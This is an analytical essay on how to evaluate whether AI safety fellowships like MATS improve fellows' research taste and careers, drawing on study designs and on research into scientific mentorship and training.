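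The fellows were guessing at what they would have done without MATS. One said they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI company, but admitted this might not have been realistic. Another would have joined Astra, a similar fellowship in Berkeley, so even an accurate answer can mean that someone would have received much the same training elsewhere. MATS could easily check these guesses by finding out what the applicants it narrowly rejected did that winter.

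About a third of the alumni MATS surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research on their own. That is reasonable, but some of these alumni had savings or a job to return to, and some mentioned the free housing, office and food. Someone willing to spend ten weeks at MATS without a stipend might not be willing to spend ten weeks working alone without pay.

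Kidd defended MATS in the discussion of the audit, saying that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible and that it deliberately selects the strongest applicants. MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job at an organisation such as Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute, so people who could get such a job straight away would presumably take it.

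This is a good argument that most fellows had no better option when they started, but they might have found one a year later. Kidd also quoted Jesse Hoogland, who thought that something like the developmental interpretability agenda would probably have existed anyway, but more than a year later. If Hoogland is right, the agenda is not good evidence that MATS taught him taste, although having it a year earlier may matter a great deal in AI safety.

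Fellowships clearly give some people the opportunity to do research they couldn't otherwise afford to do. MATS now gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend, a $24,000 computing budget and free housing. But a mentor's criticism and other fellows' knowledge of the field can improve taste directly.

Free time is harder to classify as teaching or selection. One MATS mentor spent most of a three-month internship in 2017 sitting around and thinking about AI safety. It produced some blog posts and nothing that would impress an employer. The mentor believes it helped them think more deeply about the subject afterwards, but found it hard to say how much. If so, time to think during a fellowship can improve judgement well after the fellowship ends.

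### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters suggests a regression discontinuity study, which plots applicants' later outcomes against their application scores. If the programme has no effect, outcomes should improve smoothly as scores rise. If it helps, outcomes should jump at the admission cut-off, because applicants just above and just below it had nearly the same score but only those above got in.

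Programmes already hold past applicants' scores, and much of the information about careers and publications is public, so researchers could do the study without changing any admission decisions. They would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores. They should also publish their definition of success and their method before they look at the data, as one commenter recommended. Otherwise, a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were favourable.

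MATS would be difficult to study this way because it has no single cut-off. Mentors rank the applicants to their own streams, so researchers would have to compare the last person to receive an offer from each stream with the next person on its list. Some of those near-misses will have become fellows in another stream. Excluding them would remove some of the best people from the comparison group, so it is better to keep them, even though counting fellows as non-fellows will make the measured effect too small.

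Mentors may also use different standards in their rankings. A commenter who had managed technical hiring described a round that failed because the interviewers disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and the final scores didn't show this. A fellowship with dozens of volunteer mentors in different areas of research could easily make the same mistake.

Another objection is that the study would measure the benefit to the wrong people. Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, said that a course for 15 people is mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. But a cut-off study compares the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme, so the programme may make more difference to the fifteenth.

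Neither of them has data on this. A very able beginner might learn more from a good mentor than anyone else would, or might need the mentor least. A cut-off study can't settle which is true, but a programme could use it to decide whether to offer a few more places and to find out whether people near the cut-off can learn taste in a few months.

### Using Nanda's trainees or a lottery

Another study could compare participants in Nanda's two-stage stream, where about 24 of 32 stop after the exploration phase and the other eight continue. It could follow both groups, and would have more information about each person than an application provides because everyone has already done the research sprint.

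Comparing people who continue with those who stop would measure only what the later twelve weeks add, since both groups attend the exploration phase. Nanda also keeps the people who did best in the sprint, so researchers would need to compare only those close to the cutoff, perhaps two or three people on each side in a round. Some of those who stop go on to work with other MATS mentors, which makes the two groups more alike.

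A lottery would remove the selection effect. Most places could go to the strongest applicants as usual. For each of the last few, a mentor would name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and MATS would choose one at random. Any average difference between the winners and losers would come from the fellowship or from chance.

Some people in the discussion thought a lottery would be unfair to an applicant who might otherwise have won a place on merit. Another person suggested that programmes explain the rules in advance and give the losers a certificate saying they had reached the final selection. The certificate would reduce the harm to their careers and improve the comparison, because both groups would have some of the prestige of getting in.

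Kidd had more practical objections. Mentors volunteer their time, the best ones want to work only with the best people, and MATS can't force them to accept someone else. He expects the most important results to appear 6 to 18 months after the programme, and thinks AI may reach human level in only a few years. Accepting even slightly worse fellows could then do harm, particularly if they waste a top mentor's time.

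These objections are strong against choosing a whole cohort at random, but much weaker against a lottery between two applicants whom the mentor has already called equal. If a mentor can't tell them apart, MATS loses little by tossing a coin. If mentors say they almost never see two applicants as equal, MATS can still compare past applicants near the cut-off, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, without asking any mentor to take a fellow they didn't choose.

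None of the programmes in the audit has published a study of this kind. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but hadn't made them public. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### How many people would a study need?

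Suppose that 10% of similar people become research leads without a fellowship and 20% do with one. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people they need in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 196.

They would need about 200 fellows and 200 people who missed out. The number changes quickly with the size of the effect:

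| Become research leads without a fellowship | With a fellowship | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | About 60 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 10% | 15% | About 680 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |

The last row matters if we define a research lead strictly, for example as someone who has founded a successful research agenda. Very few people do this, so even if a programme doubled their number, the effect would be hard to prove.

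MATS's *Summer 2026* programme had 120 fellows. If MATS filled a quarter of those places by lottery, each cohort would add 30 winners, and reaching 200 would take seven cohorts. At the 2026 rate of three cohorts a year, that would take more than two years, and researchers would then have to wait to see who became a research lead. They could avoid the wait with a regression discontinuity study of past applicants, but that would need more people than a lottery does, because it also has to estimate how outcomes rise with applicants' scores.

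Most other programmes are much smaller. LASR Labs, for example, takes only 12 to 16 people at a time. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends combining data from several programmes. The combined data would show whether fellowships generally help, but not which ones do.

A small study could be worse than none if people misread it. With 30 people in each group, researchers would miss a real increase from 10% to 20% about four times out of five. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that readers would take a null result as proof that the programme had failed.

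Rejected applicants also keep applying. MATS encourages them to, and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. The autumn 2026 applicant got into MATS after both Astra and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship had rejected them. In a study of Astra or the OpenAI fellowship, this person would count as a rejected applicant, although they attended a very similar fellowship soon afterwards.

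Suppose 30% of the comparison group do this and benefit as much as the fellows. Then 13% of the comparison group become research leads instead of 10%. The gap to detect falls from 10 points to 7, and the number of people needed in each group rises from about 200 to about 440.

### Measuring taste as well as careers

Even a perfect lottery with 400 people wouldn't show why more of the winners became research leads. The winners would have better CVs and a well-known referee, and an employer might let them lead a team partly for those reasons. To find out whether the fellowship had taught them taste, researchers would have to test the judgement of both the winners and the losers.

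Pairs of research proposals would work here too. If the winners matched experts on 65% of pairs and the losers on 55%, researchers could probably detect the difference with 74 people per group judging five pairs each. In practice they would need somewhat more people, because answers from the same person tend to be correlated.

This is far fewer than 200 people per group, and the results could be ready soon after the fellowship ends. Researchers could repeat the test a year later to see whether any improvement lasted. They could also ask everyone to propose their next project without a mentor's help, then have outside experts judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them. If the winners had better jobs than the others by then but no better proposals, the fellowship had probably helped their careers more than their taste.

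## What do studies of other scientific training show?

Nobody has published a test like this for AI safety fellows. But researchers have studied how other people learn science for decades. They have mostly studied undergraduates, PhD students and postdocs (who have a PhD but usually no permanent job yet).

| Training | Typical length | What people work on | What studies have mostly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
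| Boot camp for PhD students | 2 days to 2 weeks | Lessons and exercises | Research skills, papers, sense of belonging |
| Summer bridge programme for PhD students | 4 to 8 weeks | Skills training and getting to know the department | The same |
| Undergraduate summer research | About 2 months | Part of a laboratory's project | Students' ratings of themselves |
| MATS main programme | 10 to 12 weeks | One research project | Fellows' and mentors' ratings, papers, jobs |
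| Postdoctoral fellowship | 2 to 3 years | Research in a senior scientist's laboratory | Papers and grants |
| Doctorate | 4 years or more | A thesis | Research skills, papers, prizes, professorships |

A fellowship is longer than a boot camp and centres on a real project, but it is much shorter than a doctorate. Hardly any of these studies measured how well people choose problems, so most are better evidence about experimental taste, or about careers in general, than about strategic taste.

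### Boot camps

In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) followed 294 life science students at 53 American universities through the first two years of their PhDs. Forty-eight of them had attended a boot camp or bridge programme in the summer before or after their first year. The students answered surveys and handed in research writing they had produced alone, once before the PhD and once in each year. Without knowing who had written each piece, two biologists scored it on skills such as framing a testable hypothesis, designing an experiment and recognising a study's limitations.

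The 48 students who attended did no better than the others on any of 115 comparisons. Two comparisons reached the usual 5% significance level in one version of the analysis and four did in another, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. These significant differences all favoured the students who had not attended, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

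This is a better test than most fellowships have had, because it had a comparison group and blind scoring. But 48 people is a small group. For a single comparison, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above 67% of those who didn't attend. Feldon and colleagues could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and correcting for 115 comparisons made one even harder to detect. The students also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

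Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, responded on behalf of the Carpentries, an organisation that teaches researchers coding and data skills in short workshops. Word objected that the study had combined programmes with different aims. If 10 of the 48 students learned to write grant proposals and 15 learned statistics, averaging the results of all 48 could hide each group's improvement. Everyone in the study also went on to start or continue a PhD, which may have taught the students who hadn't attended a programme the same things within a year.

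The second objection matters more for fellowships. A study can detect a boot camp's benefit only if it is still visible after a year of full-time research training. Many applicants who miss a place at MATS get no such training afterwards, so a fellowship's effect should be easier to detect. Fellows also spend around 480 hours on research in twelve weeks, compared with perhaps 80 in the longest boot camps. The null result is therefore weak evidence that fellowships teach nothing.

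It is much stronger evidence against relying on what participants say. Earlier studies had found that students were very satisfied with boot camps. Feldon and colleagues explain this with research showing that people tend to feel they learn more from concentrated teaching than from the same teaching spread over a longer period, although tests show they learn less. Fellows who have just finished twelve intense weeks in Berkeley could easily make the same mistake.

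In one experiment, students who took a statistics course over six months understood the material better than students who covered it in eight weeks. If research judgement works the same way, a fellow might learn more from twelve weeks of mentoring spread over a year than from twelve consecutive weeks. MATS already does some of this with its extension phase.

Feldon and colleagues also cite evidence that graduate students improve little at experimental design and data analysis until they can use the research literature well and form testable hypotheses. This gives some reason to doubt Nanda's advice to learn the fast skills first. A fellow who has read very little may run 36 experiments and learn less from them than someone who knows what results other researchers would have expected.

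A boot camp with a narrower aim might do better. *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp* describes a programme in which trainees got feedback on their own research proposals from peers and faculty. Afterwards, 76% of those who answered the survey thought it had at least moderately improved their research project or questions. This measure is unusually close to strategic taste, but it relies on participants' own opinions, and trainees who improved one proposal may still need as much help with the next.

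### Undergraduate research

Undergraduate research is more like a fellowship, because students join a real project under a scientist. Linn, Palmer and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of it in *Undergraduate research experiences* (Science, 2015). Students usually rate these experiences highly, and many studies report that they keep people in science. Linn and colleagues judged the evidence for such claims weak, because more than half of the studies relied on surveys or interviews in which students reported their own gains. The more convincing studies found some benefits, including from mentoring, but students often came away with ideas they hadn't connected into a coherent understanding.

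A more recent example shows why self-reports are hard to use. *Increasing STEM Skills, Knowledge and Interest Among Diverse Students* evaluates a nine-week summer programme at the University of California, San Francisco, almost as long as the main programme at MATS. Students rated themselves before and after on 20 items, including research skills and readiness for a research career. Their average rating rose on all 20 items, and the rise was statistically significant on 18. Either the programme improved nearly everything the students rated, or students who enjoyed it rated themselves higher on every item. At MATS, fellows' ratings of all four abilities also rose.

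We can learn more by comparing programmes of different lengths. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* compared trainees from a two-year programme with those from an accelerated one-year version. The two-year group had higher ratings for research skills and more publications and presentations. The groups were about equally likely to go to graduate school, and felt equally strongly that they were scientists.

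Students had more time to publish in two years than in one, and different kinds of students may have joined each programme. Still, the same pattern is plausible for fellowships. A short programme may be enough to bring someone into a field and make them feel they belong there, while their research skills keep benefiting from more time.

### Who teaches PhD students from day to day?

Feldon's group kept following the same students, and their second result is more useful in practice for fellowships. *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) reported on four years of blind-scored writing. In the students' second year, the researchers had also asked them who took part in laboratory activities such as discussing ideas in the field, designing experiments and interpreting data.

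Students' skills were more likely to improve steadily if postdocs joined in laboratory discussions, with an odds ratio of 4.2 (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 11.1). If 25% of students improved steadily in laboratories where postdocs stayed out of discussions, for example, this odds ratio would mean that about 58% did where postdocs joined in. That is a little more than twice as likely, not four times. Given the confidence interval, the true figure in this example could be anywhere from 35% to 79%.

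Feldon and colleagues found that the presence of postdocs in a laboratory did not by itself predict students' skill development. Senior PhD students also helped. When they joined discussions, junior students were more likely to move up a skill level, or stay at the highest one, between their third and fourth years. The study found no such relationship for anything the head of the laboratory did.

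Supervisors may still help students despite that last finding, because most heads of laboratories probably join in discussions, which leaves few students without this benefit to compare with the rest. Some important data were also missing, including 57% of the fourth-year writing scores. Laboratories where postdocs speak up may be better places to learn for other reasons, perhaps because the head encourages people to argue.

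Other evidence supports this general finding, at least for technique. *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities* is based on interviews with 32 students in Britain and the United States. Of these, 26 had learned their experimental techniques mainly from postdocs or more senior students.

Most fellowships lack a close equivalent to the senior PhD student. A MATS fellow spends most of the week among other beginners. The nearest equivalent is probably a fellow in the extension phase, who made the same mistakes six months ago and still remembers them. If the laboratory results carry over to fellowships, a programme could help its new fellows cheaply by seating them near extension fellows and inviting both groups to the same research meetings.

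In the same study, only about 35% of the students improved steadily over the four years, and for roughly half, scores stayed flat or fell slightly. Some of this may reflect the measure, since a rushed thesis proposal in year three can score worse than a polished report from year one. But the scoring covered mainly experimental taste, which people should learn faster than other kinds, and many students showed no clear improvement after four years of full-time training, so a large gain in twelve weeks would be surprising.

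### Students of great scientists

The best-known evidence that scientists pass on taste comes from Nobel laureates. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied the 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning work in the United States by 1972. More than half of them, 48, had worked as students, postdocs or junior collaborators under an older laureate. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* describes a later network analysis that similarly found that laureates have unusually many other laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants.

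Zuckerman also interviewed 41 laureates, who generally considered facts the least important thing they had learned from their mentors. They talked instead about standards, ways of thinking and a sense of which problems mattered, which is a good description of research taste. But future laureates had often sought out the best mentors, who could choose among the best students.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to account for this selection effect. They had records on about 37,000 mentors and protégés (the mentors' former students) in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who never won one but had been similar beforehand on 11 attributes, including citations, publications, number of students and university rank. If students could judge mentors only by such attributes,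 both groups of mentors should have attracted equally good students.

Protégés of the future prizewinners were about five times as likely to win a prize themselves. They were about twice as likely after adjustments for other differences, such as their own citations and how often they wrote papers with their mentors.

For about the first ten years after graduation, protégés of the future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the comparison group. They then overtook the others. Someone who surveyed these scientists after five years would have wrongly concluded that the comparison group had better mentors. Most surveys of fellowship alumni are done much sooner than that.

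We would expect this if the future prizewinners had taught their students to choose harder problems that take longer to prove worthwhile. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that protégés may have absorbed tacit knowledge, which can include how to select problems and frame questions, and which they could then apply to their own topics. But they didn't measure this knowledge.

A famous mentor can also help by nominating former students for prizes, and committees may take more notice of those students. Ma and colleagues found an equally large gap among students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, but many of these students could have won their own prizes after the mentor became famous. The matching may also be incomplete, since an ambitious student who talks to two equally cited professors might notice which one has the better ideas.

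Even if the effect is real, we can't tell how much of it a fellow would get, because these mentors supervised doctoral students for years. Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did worse when their mentor had more students, which suggests that a mentor's attention matters as well as their ability.

### Should a student leave the mentor's topic?

Ma and colleagues found that protégés succeeded more often when they studied different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with that mentor. Mentors may judge success differently. In an older study that Ma and colleagues cite, when 62 highly productive academics named their most successful protégés, they mostly chose people whose careers were nearly identical to their own. A fellowship that relies on mentors' ratings could have the same bias, because a mentor may credit a fellow with good taste for wanting to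 continue the mentor's work.

*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024), a larger study, supports a more moderate conclusion. Xing, Sun and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they built a network of the two scientists' papers, linking any two that a later paper had cited together. They measured the distance between the pair's topics as the average number of steps between the mentor's papers and the student's papers.

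Students whose work was at a moderate distance from their mentor's had the most citations over their careers. Those who stayed very close or moved very far away had fewer. A second measure of distance, based on the meaning of the text, gave the same pattern. Ma and colleagues had estimated a straight-line relationship, which can't show that a moderate distance is best.

Xing and colleagues also divided each mentor's topics into primary ones, where the mentor published most, and secondary ones. Students who later overtook their mentors tended to build their reputations early on in the mentor's secondary topics, then add new topics of their own. This makes sense because the mentor knows enough about a secondary topic to give good advice but hasn't already published most of the obvious results. The pattern is also partly a result of how the comparison is made, since a student can more easily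 overtake a mentor on a topic where the mentor has published less.

In chemistry and neuroscience, students who kept writing papers with their mentor after the first five years had less impact. In physics, the same was true of students who collaborated with their mentor often during the first five years. But in all three fields, students who shared more collaborators with their mentor did better. Fellowships are good at providing this kind of contact because fellows also meet their mentor's colleagues.

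We shouldn't conclude that a fellow will do better by changing topic. People with good ideas of their own are more likely to leave their mentor's topic, and would probably have succeeded anyway. The analysis of topic distance also covers only people with careers of at least 30 years, so it leaves out anyone who tried to become independent early, failed and left science. And citations are a poor guide to whether a problem matters for AI safety.

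The study suggests that a sensible second project for a former fellow would be a question their mentor finds interesting but has never had time for. This would give the fellow a real choice while someone can still warn them about a bad one. The scientists Xing and colleagues studied moved away from their mentors' research over decades, so a fellow who is still close to the mentor's agenda after a year hasn't necessarily failed to learn strategic taste.

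Having several mentors may also help people become independent. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists, mostly in mathematics and related fields, and counted how many PhD students each went on to supervise. Scientists who had more than one supervisor went on to supervise more students on average. Those whose supervisors came from very different areas were more likely to have many students, but also more likely to have none. This is a reason for a fellow to want a second opinion, though perhaps not from someone in an unrelated field, because the fellow would have only twelve weeks to combine the two fields.

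### Fellowships that people narrowly missed

Economists have run the kind of cut-off study that Thomas-Walters proposes for AI safety programmes. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) uses applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH mostly funds those with the best scores.

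Winning a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of around 20%. This is a modest effect for two or three years of support. Many of the unsuccessful applicants probably found another way to do a postdoc, so the estimate compares the fellowship with their most likely alternative.

A newer study measures an outcome closer to strategic taste. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* covers people who applied for these fellowships between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised their chance of later winning an R01, the main NIH grant for independent researchers, by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points. R01 applicants propose their own research, so to win they must choose a problem that experts think is worth funding. But the fellowship itself and the extra papers also help an application, so some of the increase may not come from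 better taste.

*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* mentions earlier research in which longer postdocs were not associated with better academic jobs. People who can't find a job often stay in a postdoc for longer, so this is weak evidence about how much people learn in the extra years. Comparisons between MATS fellows who do six-month and twelve-month extensions could have the same problem.

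Smaller programmes can also follow the people they reject. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* compared 55 fellows from a mentored programme for cancer researchers with 47 unsuccessful applicants. That is 102 people in total, fewer than a single summer cohort at MATS. The study used application details and public records of publications and grants, so it didn't need a survey. The groups were similar in several respects, but the comparison can't rule out a selection effect.

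### When the professors disappeared

In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities. Some mathematics departments lost several of their best people, while others lost nobody. The PhD students had chosen their departments before they could have known about the dismissals, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could separate the effect of good teachers from the effect of good students.

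Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, found large effects. An increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors, measured by their research, had these effects on its PhD students:

| Outcome | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a top journal | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations over their career | +16 percentage points |

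The first result could easily come from borrowed judgement. The effects in the other two last well beyond the thesis, as we would expect if good professors had taught their students something. But a professor forced into exile also couldn't recommend a student for a job or introduce them to colleagues, and a student whose first paper does well has an easier time afterwards.

Waldinger's study is the best evidence here that senior researchers improve their students' careers and don't just attract better students, but the training it covers is very different from a fellowship. Waldinger measured the quality of whole departments, in a field where a good supervisor can often tell quickly whether a proof works. The students would normally have had years with these professors, while a fellow gets about twenty hours with one mentor. Even if fellows receive the same kind of teaching, we have no good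 way to scale Waldinger's estimates down to so little time.
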